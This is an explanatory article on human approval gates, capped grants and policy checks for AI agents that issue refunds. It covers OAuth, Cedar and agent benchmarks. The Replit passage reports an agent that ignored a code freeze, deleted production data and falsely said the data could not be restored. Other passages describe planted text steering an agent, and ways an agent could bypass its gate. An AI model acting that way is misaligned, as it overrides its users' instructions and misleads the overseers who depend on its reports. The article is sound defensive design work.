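# Human approval gates and capped grants for AI agent actions such as refunds

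## What is an approval gate, and what is a capped grant?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It may look up an order, send an email, issue a refund or delete a record. Some of these actions are easy to reverse, but a payment to the wrong person may never be recovered, and a deleted database can be restored only if someone kept a copy. Two controls limit the harm. An approval gate blocks an action until it passes a policy check and, where the policy requires it, a person approves it. A capped grant is a recorded permission for a named agent to perform stated actions up to a limit, which may be an amount, a resource, a number of uses or a period. With a capped grant, someone decides in advance what the agent may do without asking again, instead of the decision being made when each action comes up, as it is at a gate.

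### One refund, from message to money

Suppose a shop uses an AI support agent. A customer who paid $240 for order 1001, four lamps at $60 each, writes that three arrived broken. The shop's software passes this message to the model with the shop's instructions and a list of tools. The model looks up the order, works out that three lamps come to $180, and produces a tool call, which is a structured request for one operation, with its arguments. Here the operation is a refund and the arguments are order 1001 and $180.

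A tool call is only text, so nothing has happened outside the agent yet. Ordinary code turns that text into a request to the payment service, which moves the money. The effect is the $180 leaving the shop's account. A control that acts after this point can record the loss or try to recover the money, but it can't prevent the loss.

Before it pays, the payment service has to establish who is making the request and whether that party may make it. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder call the first step authentication (verifying the requester's identity) and the second authorization (granting the requester access). Here, authentication shows that the request comes from the shop's support agent, and authorization determines whether that agent may issue refunds. If a customer tricks the agent into requesting a refund, the request still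 passes authentication because it does come from the agent.

Web services commonly handle authorization with OAuth 2.0. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) sets out the standard and gives the example of a person who lets a printing service fetch her photos without giving it her password. In the refund case, the shop owns the account and approves the agent's access. An authorization server then issues the agent an access token, a string that represents a scope (the kinds of access allowed), a lifetime and other attributes. The agent sends the token with each request, and the payment service validates it before acting.

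NIST, the US standards institute, calls the component that evaluates the policy the "policy decision point" and the component that carries out the result the "policy enforcement point". The payment service acts as both when it compares the token's scope with the requested operation and then pays or refuses. The shop can add its own decision and enforcement points, for instance with a small server that receives every refund request, looks up the order, and forwards the request only if the shop's rules allow it.

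### What "refunds:write" leaves open

In Hardt's standard, a scope is a space-separated list of strings whose meaning the authorization server defines. The support agent's scope would typically be "refunds:write", which allows the holder to create refunds. The string contains no amount, recipient or order number, so a token that allows a $180 refund on order 1001 also allows $1,800 on order 1001, $180 on order 1002, or the same $180 refund forty times in an hour. Even if the payment service blocks refunds larger than what the customer paid, the agent could still refund every order of the month in full, with a valid token each time.

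*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) treats this as a known gap. It states that scopes are enough for coarse requests, such as read access to someone's profile, but not for a request to transfer 45 euros to Merchant A. The extension it defines adds a structured object to OAuth, with fields for the currency, the amount, and the recipient's name and account. A developer could instead put the limits in the scope itself, with a string such as "refunds:write:order-1001:max-180". The syntax allows this, but the payment service would enforce the limit only if it had code to parse the string and check each request against it.

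Access to a tool establishes even less about an agent's authority than a scope does. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, distinguishes what an agent can invoke from what it has authority to do. The agent needs the refund tool to do its job, so having the tool is no evidence that anyone meant to allow a particular refund.

### Instruction, policy check, approval and grant

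The easiest remedy is an instruction in the prompt, such as "Never refund more than the customer is owed." The model reads this as text in the same context as the customer's message and will probably follow it most of the time, but no component checks the resulting tool call against it. Zhou and Zhang identify this mixing of instructions with outside material as a basic difficulty with agents, and argue that text should not gain authority merely by entering the context. An instruction cannot prevent this, because it works only when the model interprets all the text correctly.

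A policy check is code outside the model. It takes the arguments of the tool call, looks up any records it needs, and allows the action, refuses it or sends it to a person. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* break the work into successive tests. Applied to the refund, these check whether the amount is a number, whether order 1001 exists, whether this agent may issue refunds and, if the policy requires approval, whether a person accepted this exact refund. A request can pass the first two tests and still fail the third. None of the tests uses the customer's message as input, so a persuasive message does not change the result. However, the code cannot check whether the lamps were broken, because payment records do not contain that information.

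With a human approval gate, the system holds a refund, shows it to an approver, and releases it only if the approver says yes. The approver might check the request by looking at photographs or calling the warehouse, but a busy approver might approve it without checking.

With a capped grant, the shop records in advance that the support agent may refund up to $200 on order 1001, once, before midnight. The $180 refund is within the grant, so it goes through without human review. Code still has to compare each request with the grant, so enforcement is again a policy check, but the grant also records that someone gave this agent authority, which expires or can be withdrawn. A section below covers the other forms a cap can take.

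The differences show up when the model requests the wrong amount. Suppose the customer is due $180. In one case, the model adds an extra zero and requests $1,800. In another, the customer adds a fake warehouse note saying that all four lamps were destroyed, and the model requests $240.

| Control, used alone | The model requests $1,800 by mistake | Planted text leads the model to request $240 |
|---|---|---|
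| Instruction in the prompt | No barrier once the model has erred | No barrier once the model has believed the text |
| Policy check: no more than the customer paid | Refuses | Allows, because the customer did pay $240 |
| Human approval | Stops it if the approver compares the amount with the order | Stops it if the approver checks the claim with the warehouse |
| Capped grant: $200 on order 1001 | Refuses | Refuses |

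The cap looks best here partly because the examples suit it. If the customer lies and no lamp is broken, the false $180 claim passes both the policy check and the grant. Of the four controls, only a careful approver has much chance of catching it. The grant guarantees that the shop loses no more than $200 on this order, whatever the model outputs. A shop can combine the two by using a grant for refunds up to $200 and an approver for anything larger. This fits Zhou and Zhang's definition of approval as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or expands an existing grant.

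So the policy check and the capped grant still enforce the conditions they can test when the model errs or follows planted text. Human approval is a weaker protection because the model can pass on false information to the approver, although it cannot skip them. These protections assume that the agent has no other way to move money. If the agent program holds the "refunds:write" token and has a tool for running code, a misled model can bypass the shop's gate by calling the payment service directly. The protections also fail if the agent can edit its own grant or answer its own approval request.

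### The Replit deletion of July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a platform that writes and runs software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had repeated this instruction in eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still ran destructive commands against the production database (the live one, with real data) and deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he was able to restore it.

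Much of the detail, including the count of warnings, comes from Lemkin's side, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central fact. He wrote on 20 July, in a post that NDTV reproduced, that the agent had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". The popular explanation that the agent "panicked" when its queries returned empty results is less reliable, because it came from the agent's own output, which was wrong about the backup in the same episode. The stakes were also lower than some headlines suggested. Heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a report on the German technology site, notes that the app was a demo, although the deleted data were real.

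Heise reports that Replit was then using one database for preview, testing and production, and SaaStr reports that the agent had direct access to it during development. The destructive command came over a connection that had permission to execute it, and nothing on the path to the database enforced the freeze, which existed only in the conversation. UT Austin's slides likewise explain that the freeze was only text that the model could ignore, while one credential reached both the development and the production data.

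SFist (2025), citing PCMag, describes screenshots in which Lemkin told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". This was in effect a request for human approval, and Fortune likewise reports that the agent broke explicit instructions not to proceed without it. But the platform did not hold the command until he answered, as an approval gate would. A written demand for approval is still an instruction, which the model can fail to follow.

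Replit's main repair was to begin separating development and production databases, with the agent confined to development by default. Its documentation now describes a separate production database for each published app. This is close to a capped grant in which the cap limits the resources the agent can reach. Replit also improved its restore function and announced a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes without putting the live code at risk. SaaStr welcomed these steps but doubted that they amounted to an enforceable freeze. Enforcing a freeze would require a component that every change to the code or data must pass through, and that blocks all changes while the freeze is on.

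The shop cannot fully adopt the main repair. A coding agent can do most of its work on a copy of the data, but a refund to a test account does not help the customer with the broken lamps. An agent that pays people needs access to the real account, so the shop has to control which payments go through.

### Older principles

Approval gates and capped grants are older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles include least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from accident or error, and a capped grant is useful for the same reason. A support agent that only issues refunds should not be able to pay new suppliers, and if its refunds rarely exceed $200, a $200 cap on what it can issue on its own will rarely interfere with its work.

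Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object. The Replit database would have failed that test for the freeze, and so would a payment gate that the agent can bypass. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned against saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority may have changed since. If someone approves a refund at 9 a.m. and it runs at 5 p.m., the approval is a remembered result.

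They also wanted systems to refuse by default and permit only listed actions. Suppose the shop adds a store-credit tool and forgets to write a rule for it. The tool won't work if the gate lists permitted actions, and someone will complain the same day. If the gate lists forbidden actions instead, the tool will work without any limit, and perhaps no one will notice for months.

Approval by a second person goes back to what Saltzer and Schroeder called separation of privilege, the idea behind a bank deposit box that needs two keys. If different people hold the keys, no single accident or deception is enough to open the box. Having an employee approve an agent's proposed refund gives the same protection only if the employee has some information about order 1001 that doesn't come from the agent. If the employee sees only the agent's summary, one false note from a "warehouse" may mislead them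 both.

Organizations have also long tied authority to rank. In Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings but cannot print the passenger list, so a police request for the list has to go to the right level of management. Spending limits work the same way. A clerk might refund up to $50 alone, a supervisor up to $500, and a manager anything above that. A capped grant gives the software agent a similar limit, and the approval gate sends larger requests to someone with more authority. The tutorial's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that creates an opportunity for human judgment before access.

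Zhou and Zhang explain why these principles are harder to apply to an agent than to a clerk's terminal. To apply least privilege, someone must know what the job requires, but an agent chooses among several ways of doing it. The support agent might settle the complaint with a card refund, store credit or three new lamps, and each needs a different permission. To apply complete mediation, someone must be able to find every access to check, but a single action by an agent can affect several services. A refund might also send the customer an email and change the stock count, and a gate in front of the payment service would check neither.

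## Which actions should wait for a person?

A shop that holds every refund for approval pays for the agent and also for an employee to repeat the agent's work. The employee has to divide the working day among all the requests in the queue, and a later section covers how well people judge under that load. So the shop needs a way to pick out the refunds that are worth a second look.

### What makes a refund consequential

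The amount is the easiest criterion to check because it appears in the tool call, and a wrong $180 refund costs more than a wrong $18 refund. But the amount overstates the harm when the shop can get the money back. The shop can cancel store credit until the customer spends it, whereas money in a stranger's bank account usually comes back only if the stranger cooperates. The relevant criterion is therefore the part of the amount that the shop can't recover.

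The recipient of a refund matters because someone who has taken over a customer's account gains little if the money goes back to the card that paid for the order, but can steal it if it goes to a new card. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes an agent that stores facts from its tools in a structured record. In one example, a customer returning an order paid for with a gift card asks for the $989.70 refund to go to a Mastercard. Before the refund runs, code compares the proposed destination with the order's payment history and sends the request back for correction. The customer then accepts a refund to the gift card, and the return goes through. The comparison takes no judgment, so the shop doesn't need a person to make it.

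One refund normally affects one customer. But an agent that reads complaints about late deliveries might propose a $5 credit for each of the 3,000 people who ordered that week. Each credit is small, but the batch costs $15,000 and would be awkward to take back. Novelty is harder to measure. The first refund in a foreign currency, or the first after the shop changes the model behind its agent, may be correct, but the shop has no record of how often the agent gets such cases wrong.

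Whether an action should wait for a person also depends on recent similar actions. Forty refunds of $45 in an hour come to $1,800, but a check that tests each one separately would find nothing odd, whether the cause is fraud, a bug or one large refund split into several. *Authoring temporal policies*, part of AWS's documentation for its AgentCore agent service, gives a rule that adds up the transfers of the last five minutes and refuses the one that brings the total to 3,000. The rule counts only transfers within one session, so it misses a total spread over several sessions.

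These criteria can outweigh the amount. Suppose a customer requests a $30 refund for a lampshade that arrived broken, and it is the account's fifth such claim this month. A person should review the claim before the shop pays. Another customer cancels a $900 lamp order an hour after placing it. The warehouse record shows that the order hasn't shipped, and the refund would go to the original card. If the agent misunderstood and the customer still wants the lamps, they can order again because the shop still has them. The mistake would cost a card fee and perhaps a sale, so an approver would add little.

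### A refund policy with three outcomes

The policy below is deliberately simpler than that. It applies when nobody has recorded a grant for the refund, such as the $200 grant on order 1001 in the previous section. The first matching line determines the outcome, and any error while the code runs counts as a refusal.

```
decide(request):
    order = find_order(request.order_id)

    if order is missing                              -> refuse
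    if request.amount is missing or not a number     -> refuse
    if request.destination is missing                -> refuse

    if request.destination != order.paid_with        -> refuse
    if request.amount > order.paid - order.refunded  -> refuse
    if request.amount > 500.00                       -> refuse
    if request.amount > 50.00                        -> ask a person
    if request.amount > 0                            -> allow

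    refuse
```

"Refuse" means the agent cannot issue the refund, even with approval. An employee can still issue it in the shop's own system, but starts from the order instead of the agent's proposal. The section on waiting describes the approval rules of Stripe, the payments company.

| Request | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $35 on order 1002, to the card that paid | Allow | Within the $50 limit |
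| $180 on order 1001, to the card that paid | Ask a person | Between $50.01 and $500 |
| $620 on order 1003, to the card that paid | Refuse | Above $500 |
| $35 on order 1002, to a new bank account | Refuse | New payment destination |
| $35 on order 1002, with no destination | Refuse | Missing field |

The last request is the same as the first except that its destination is blank. Many programs treat a blank as empty, zero or false, and a carelessly written rule would let the request through. For instance, a rule that refused only destinations marked as new would allow a request with no destination. The payment service might then fill in a default that nobody checked. A model can leave out a field by mistake or because of planted text, so a policy that allows requests with missing facts lets anyone who can influence the agent bypass the rules. Refusing does little harm here, because the agent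 can look up the card and try again. "Ask a person" is the better answer when only an employee can find out the missing fact, such as whether the parcel was crushed.

The policy still gets both awkward cases wrong, allowing the fifth $30 claim and refusing the $900 cancellation. The shop could add a line that counts the account's recent claims and another that reads the warehouse record, as long as both facts come from its own systems and not the agent.

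### Where the $50 comes from

Let p be the chance that a request is wrong, L the loss that the shop cannot recover if it pays a wrong request, d the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and c the cost of one review. Without review, the expected loss per request is p × L. With review, the shop always pays c and loses L only when the request is wrong and the reviewer misses it, which comes to c + p × (1 − d) × L. Review is cheaper when

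c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L, which simplifies to **p × d × L > c**.

As an illustration, suppose a review takes four minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour (c = $2), one request in twenty is wrong (p = 0.05), and reviewers catch four in five errors (d = 0.8). Review then saves more than it costs when the loss from a wrong request (L) is above 2 / (0.05 × 0.8), or $50. A $2 review prevents an average of $7.20 in losses when L is $180, but only $1.20 when L is $30.

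The formula also explains the two awkward cases. For the cancelled $900 order, L may be only $20, so a review would prevent about 80 cents of loss. For the fifth claim on one account, p might be one half, so reviewing that $30 refund would prevent $12 of loss. An action's amount and reversibility affect L, while an unfamiliar recipient or a new kind of request raises p. For a batch of credits, L is the loss on the whole batch.

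Reviewers also reject refunds that were correct. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a share f of the correct requests, and each such mistake costs K in repeated contact and lost custom, the condition becomes

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × K.

With f = 0.02 and K = $30, the right side rises from $2 to $2.57 and the threshold from $50 to $64.25.

The formula rests on some shaky assumptions. It uses one value of p for every amount, but customers who learn that refunds up to $50 go through without review may start to claim $49, which would raise p just below the threshold. It also keeps d fixed, although reviewers' catch rates vary. And it gives one loss of $50,000 the same weight as a thousand losses of $50, which a small shop could not accept. The threshold is sensitive to p as well and rises from $50 to $250 if only one request in a hundred is wrong.

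The $500 limit depends instead on how much the shop is willing to lose through one mistaken approval. Under the formula, a $500 refund and a $5,000 refund would both go to review, but the expected loss that remains after review, p × (1 − d) × L, is $5 on the first and $50 on the second.

### How well agents follow a written policy

The shop could do without a separate policy check if agents reliably followed the policy in their prompt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this kind of agent that much of the later work builds on. A language model plays a customer, the agent has a written policy and tools that change a database, and a program compares the final database with the correct result. The paper also introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at a task. GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8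 in the retail domain was below 25%.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. *τ-knowledge*, from Sierra, which develops the benchmark and also builds customer-service agents, reports that leading models now routinely exceed 80% on a first attempt in the airline, retail and telecom domains. Sierra's newer banking domain is harder because the agent must find the rules among 698 documents. When Sierra released it in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of tasks on the first attempt and had a pass^4 of 9.3%. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Finding the documents was only part of the difficulty, since the best first-attempt score at release was only about 40% even when the agent was given the documents it needed.

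Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a set of independent runs on the banking tasks, puts Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Artificial Analysis and Sierra ran their tests separately, so better models may not explain all of the improvement. Even the best models fail about half of these tasks.

These scores don't measure how often an agent follows the rules. An agent can fail a task by doing too little, which may annoy the customer without breaking any rule. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* explains that success in this domain depends on the updates to the database, so an agent can also break a rule and still pass. For example, an agent would pass if it issued the right refund without first getting a confirmation that the policy requires.

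*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured that gap by giving seven models 120 tasks from banking, insurance and four other regulated fields, and scoring the result and the required steps separately. The agent reached the right result in 69.3% of the 840 runs, but it also followed the required steps in only 13.8% of them. In banking the figures were 94.3% and 5.7%. In one example, the agent correctly files a customer's dispute over an unauthorized payment but never tells the customer that the bank also needs the complaint in writing, or where to send it.

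A language model did much of this grading, and 329 of the 466 runs that reached the right result by a faulty process failed only its checks. An expert also graded 120 runs and agreed with 95% of the model's failing verdicts, so grading errors probably do not explain a gap this large. But the team had used those same 120 runs to develop the grader, so this check is weaker than one on new runs. The missed steps were also often disclosures, and an approval gate on the final action would not ensure those were made unless its policy tested for them.

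### Rules in code

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested policy checks written in code on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The benchmark's cancellation tool cancels any existing booking, even when the airline's policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of the failures left the database in the wrong state without any error message.

They then placed four checks in front of the tools that change bookings. The smaller model's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with new random seeds gave nearly the same gain. GPT-5.2's rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they did not repeat that test. Nearly all of the smaller model's gain came from one rule, which tests whether a booking is eligible for cancellation and was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Only 5% of the calls that another rule blocked should have been blocked. The code applied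 both rules with perfect consistency, but *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that determinism does not make a set of rules correct or complete.

A shop can write such rules in an ordinary programming language, as in the pseudocode above, or in a language made for policies. One of these is Cedar, which AWS developed. The automatic part of the refund policy might look like this, with the amount in cents:

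```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
) when {
  context.amountCents > 0 &&
  context.amountCents <= 5000 &&
  context.toOriginalCard == true
};
```

Cedar denies requests by default, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides any permits. If a rule causes an error, Cedar skips it. This is safe for the rule above because if the request lacks the field toOriginalCard, Cedar skips the permit and denies the refund, since no other rule allows it.

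The same behavior is dangerous if the shop permits all refunds and adds a rule that forbids those to a new destination. If a field that the rule needs is missing, Cedar skips the rule and the refund goes through. One Cloud Please, a blog on cloud computing, demonstrates this with a rule that should block connections to an administrator's endpoint from outside the administrators' network. The software left out the network field instead of setting it to false, and Cedar allowed the connection. Cedar's security guidance warns developers about skipped rules and explains how to validate policies against a schema, which describes the fields that requests contain.

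A rule also needs facts from a source the agent does not control. AWS explains that in AgentCore, the context available to a Cedar rule is limited to the tool's input parameters. If toOriginalCard were one of those parameters, the rule would rely on the agent's word that the refund was going to the original card. The shop could instead have its own code look up the card, or it could use AgentCore's temporal rules. AWS shows one that permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned in the same session.

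Even a rule that uses accurate facts may not do what its author intended. The refund example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is meant to allow "$500 or less", but its code requires an amount below 500, so AgentCore would deny a refund of exactly $500.

Cedar can return only allow or deny, so asking a person takes a second step. If Cedar denies the action "refund", the gate can check whether Cedar permits a second action, such as "refundWithApproval", and hold the request if so. Rego, the language of the open-source Open Policy Agent, can return any value, such as "allow", "refuse" or "ask". But Rego treats the condition "not input.new_destination" as true when the field is absent, so a rule that allows refunds on that condition would also allow a request that omits the field.

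### A language model as the policy checker

Some rules are hard to write as code, such as a policy that lets staff be generous to "a customer who has had repeated trouble". A model can read the conversation and judge whether that description fits. *ToolGuardian* reports encouraging results from a model that evaluated policy using structured facts, explicit guidance and a fixed answer format, but each decision uses tokens, and the model may judge the same case differently another time. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls a policy that exists only in a prompt a "Pretty Please" policy and recommends a hard mechanism wherever the rule is definite enough for one, as the $500 limit clearly is.

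A model can also help write rules that code then applies. AWS shows how to convert a sentence about refunds under $500 into Cedar, and warns that the sentence must be unambiguous. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into checks that run without a model and rely on tool results and the customer's messages, never on the agent's own claims. The shop can read and test such a rule before any money depends on it.

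*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a model to guide the agent while it works. First, a model turns the written policy into a graph of steps, which people check. For a refund, the steps might be to identify the customer, find the order, establish the damage, confirm the amount and only then pay. Before the agent answers each customer message, a second model, the verifier, reads the conversation, finds the first open step in the graph, and sends the agent its next instruction. The verifier accepts facts about eligibility only if a tool result confirms them, but it accepts the customer's choices and consent from the customer's messages.

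With GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, PolicyGuide raised the average pass^4 across the three τ²-bench domains from 0.42 to 0.62. Most of the gain came from telecom, where troubleshooting follows long ordered procedures. The score there rose from 0.19 to 0.61. In retail, the domain closest to the shop, it rose from 0.596 to 0.614, a difference that was not statistically significant. Giving the agent the same graph in its prompt, without the verifier, did not help it complete more of the permitted changes.

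ToolGuard compiles the policy into code that checks individual tool calls, while PolicyGuard has a model check each proposed change. The table compares their airline results, measured as first-attempt success with GPT-5.4.

| Safeguard | Tasks where policy forbids the change | Tasks where policy permits it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| ToolGuard (code) | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| PolicyGuard (model) | 100% | 44.2% |
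| PolicyGuide (model with graph) | 97.9% | 58.7% |

The code did well at stopping forbidden changes, but the agent completed only half as many of the permitted ones. This result comes from one set of compiled rules and may not hold for a short, tested refund policy. Still, it means a shop should count both the good and bad refunds its rules block.

In a separate test with 20 tasks, simulated customers lied about their eligibility. They obtained a forbidden change in 20% of attempts without a safeguard, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide. The verifier costs about $0.40 per conversation, less than the $2 assumed above for a human review. But PolicyGuide is advisory. It blocks only the first unauthorized change after each customer message, so an agent that ignores the advice and immediately repeats the call gets through. If the verifier fails, the agent carries on without it. For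 actions that move money, the shop would still need a gate that the agent cannot pass by repeating the call.

### Enforcement at a trusted tool boundary

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe a gate of that kind in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. They work at Redpanda Data, which runs a production version of the system, and they tested a simplified one. Every tool call goes through a proxy, a program between the agent and the service, and the agent never holds the service's credential. The proxy translates each call into an operation, a resource and a set of arguments, then applies Cedar rules from two sources. The data's owner sets the most that any agent may do, and each agent's builder can narrow those limits but not widen them.

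The result is permit, deny or defer, as in the refund policy, and the strictest applicable outcome takes effect. A deferred call waits for an outside decision, and the proxy sends nothing to the service in the meantime. The proxy can also change what passes through it, for example by limiting a search to one customer's orders or removing card details from the answer before the model reads it.

The experiment used simulated versions of Jira, which tracks software issues, and ServiceNow, which handles IT requests. Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI worked through 71 tasks with and without the proxy, and in both cases their prompts included six data-handling rules. A run failed if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change went through. The proxy cut the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%. When the analysis gave each family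 of similar tasks equal weight, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points.

Most of those failures were leaks of data to the model, which matter less for refunds than forbidden changes do. Agents completed forbidden changes in 8.1% of runs with neither the prompt rules nor the proxy, in 5.5% with the rules alone, and in none with the proxy added. In another comparison, a model reviewed the agent's replies before the user saw them, but the failure rate was still 58.6% because the tools had already run.

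The proxy also reduced the share of runs in which the agent did what the user asked, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of this drop was intended, since 12 of the tasks asked for something the policy was meant to deny or defer. On the five tasks the proxy should have passed unchanged, agents fulfilled 90% of the requests, but five tasks are too few to estimate how often it would obstruct ordinary work. The share of runs in which the agent finished allowed work without a leak or a forbidden change rose from 22.0% to 58.9%.

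Only two of the 71 tasks called for a deferral. The test confirmed that a deferred call sends nothing, but no person approved a deferred call, and the proxy never resumed one. The test also didn't cover limits on the combined total of several actions. The results therefore support the "refuse" lines of the shop's policy much better than the line that requires a person's approval.

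## Where do the checks sit in the authorization flow?

The shop's policy requires a person to approve a $180 refund, but it doesn't specify which component requests the approval, or when. Software can check the agent's authority at three points: when the authorization server issues the access token, when the payment service receives the refund request, and when the payment service moves the money. Different information is available at each point.

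### One refund at three moments

Suppose the authorization server issues the support agent a one-hour token at 9:00. The server can check which program is requesting the token and for which scope, but it can't check the refund on order 1001, because the customer with the broken lamps won't write until 9:30. It also makes only one decision, however many refunds follow. Gazitt (2026), in *AuthZEN Profile for OAuth 2.0 Token Issuance*, counts this as an advantage because the overhead of the decision is spread over every later use of the token. For the shop it is also a weakness, because one decision at 9:00 may cover forty refunds by 10:00.

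At 9:40 the payment service receives the request to refund $180 on order 1001. Its records show that the customer paid $240 and has received no refund, but not whether the lamps broke. The service also can't verify that a manager agreed to the refund unless the request includes proof that it can check.

A few seconds later, the service commits the refund. If an employee on the phone with the same customer refunds $120 in those seconds, the agent's $180 would bring the total to $300 on a $240 order. A check at commit can catch this and refuse the agent's refund. But commit is a poor time to ask a person for approval, because the service would have to lock the order until someone answered. A later section covers what to check again at commit.

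A person can review a refund only after the agent has worked out the details, and must decide before the money moves. A system with human approval therefore has to either hold the agent's request for review or require the agent to obtain a new token for that one refund.

### OAuth and the refund's details

In the most familiar form of OAuth 2.0, the messages run as follows:

1. The shop's software sends the manager's browser to the authorization server, with the software's identifier and the scope "refunds:write".
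2. The manager signs in and agrees.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the software with a short-lived code.
4. The software exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The software sends the payment service a refund request with the token attached.
6. The payment service validates the token, compares its scope with the request, and pays or refuses.

The manager takes part only in step 2, perhaps months before order 1001 exists, and gives a standing grant that covers every refund the scope allows. The authorization server can also issue a refresh token, which the software trades for new access tokens without involving the manager again. In another form of OAuth, the software obtains a token in its own name and no person takes part.

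Rich Authorization Requests, the extension that can describe a payment of 45 euros to one merchant, changes what these messages carry. The software adds a parameter called authorization_details to its request in step 1. For the refund, it might look like this:

```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "refund",
    "actions": ["create"],
    "identifier": "order-1001",
    "refundAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "180.00" }
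  }
]
```

The authorization server can show the manager these details in step 2, and it returns the details it granted with the token in step 4. The payment service can then compare the granted details with the request in step 6. RFC 9396, which defines the extension, supplies common fields such as "actions" and "identifier", but the two services have to agree on what a refund entry contains. The "refundAmount" field is invented for this example, and the payment service would need code to enforce it.

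An entry can also request more than its author meant. As Gazitt explains, an entry that lists two actions and two locations requests all four combinations. A program that should only create refunds at one location and only cancel them at another has to send two entries.

OAuth's specifications leave the decision to grant a request to each authorization server's own policy. Gazitt's individual proposal (version 01, September 2026) proposes a standard way for the server to refer that decision to a separate policy decision point. The query has five required fields: the subject's type and identifier, the action's name, and the resource's type and identifier. The $180 fits none of these fields, so the server sends it as advisory context, which a decision point can ignore and still conform to the proposal. If the decision point does use the amount, it can put a limit into the token for the payment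 service to enforce.

The flow in steps 1 to 4 also assumes that the software is set up to request a separate token for each refund from the start. An agent that already holds a "refunds:write" token has no reason to request a narrower one unless some component refuses the first.

### An absent user and a stronger login

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a finished OpenID Foundation standard, lets the software request approval when the manager is not at a browser. The software sends the authorization server a scope and a hint that identifies the manager, such as an email address. The server returns a request ID and contacts the manager separately, typically through a phone app, where the manager signs in and agrees or declines. Meanwhile, the software checks the server for the result at intervals or waits for a notification, and it receives a token if the manager agreed.

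The request can include a short "binding message", such as "Refund $180, order 1001", which appears on both devices so that the user can match the phone prompt to the original request. The message doesn't limit the token. If the software requested "refunds:write", a manager who approves that one refund gives the agent authority over all refunds. A shop that uses CIBA for approvals would therefore need to include the detailed entry above in the request, which RFC 9396 allows.

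CIBA also requires the software to identify the person to ask, and the resulting token represents the person who signed in. This works when the manager owns the account, but it fits less well when the agent acts for a support employee and someone in finance has to approve.

In step-up authentication, defined in RFC 9470, the payment service triggers the check. The agent sends a refund request with a valid token, and the service rejects it with the error "insufficient_user_authentication". The response can specify a stronger login method, a maximum time since the last login, or both. The agent sends these requirements to the authorization server, the user signs in again, and the server issues a new token that records how and when they did so. The agent then repeats the refund request with the new token.

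A recent login doesn't show that someone approved a refund, though it can look like approval because the payment stops until a person acts. Suppose the service requires a login from the last five minutes, and the manager touches a security key at 9:41. The service now has good evidence that the manager was present, but no evidence that they consented to refund $180 on order 1001, because the login page need not have shown an order or an amount. The agent could use the same token to request $400 on order 1003. A stronger login wouldn't help, because it would only add evidence of who the manager is. The person who signs in may also lack the authority to approve the refund.

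Approval depends on authentication because the shop has to know who approved the refund. A manager might need both a recent login and a screen that shows the refund, and the service would have to verify each separately.

### The transaction challenge

*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a complement to step-up authentication. It keeps the useful part of step-up, in which the service stops the request and states what is missing, but has the service ask for approval of one operation. The document is version 00 of an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards, and it expires on 27 December 2026 unless renewed.

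The proposal separates the agent from the client. In the shop, the agent is the program that requests the refund, and the client is the surrounding support software, which deals with the authorization server. The refund would go like this:

1. The agent requests $180 on order 1001 with its ordinary token, and signals in a header that it can handle a challenge.
2. The payment service decides that this refund needs approval. It returns an error with a signed challenge, which contains the order, the amount, a reason, an expiry time and a transaction identifier.
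3. The agent passes the challenge to the client unchanged.
4. The client verifies the signature and sends the challenge to the authorization server, after showing it to the user first if the shop wants that.
5. The authorization server checks the challenge, works out who has to approve, and asks that person.
6. The client keeps asking the server for the result, by default no more than once every five seconds.
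7. If the approver agrees, the server issues a short-lived token that carries the same transaction identifier and describes the approved refund.
8. The agent repeats its request with this token, and the payment service compares the token with the challenge and with the refund before it pays.

The signature in step 2 addresses a weakness from the first section, that a misled agent can pass false information to the approver. Rosomakho and colleagues don't allow the client or the authorization server to base a decision on the agent's unprotected description. If the agent asks for $240 and describes it as $180, the approver should still see $240, because the figure comes from the payment service. The signature protects only information the payment service has, which doesn't include the state of the lamps.

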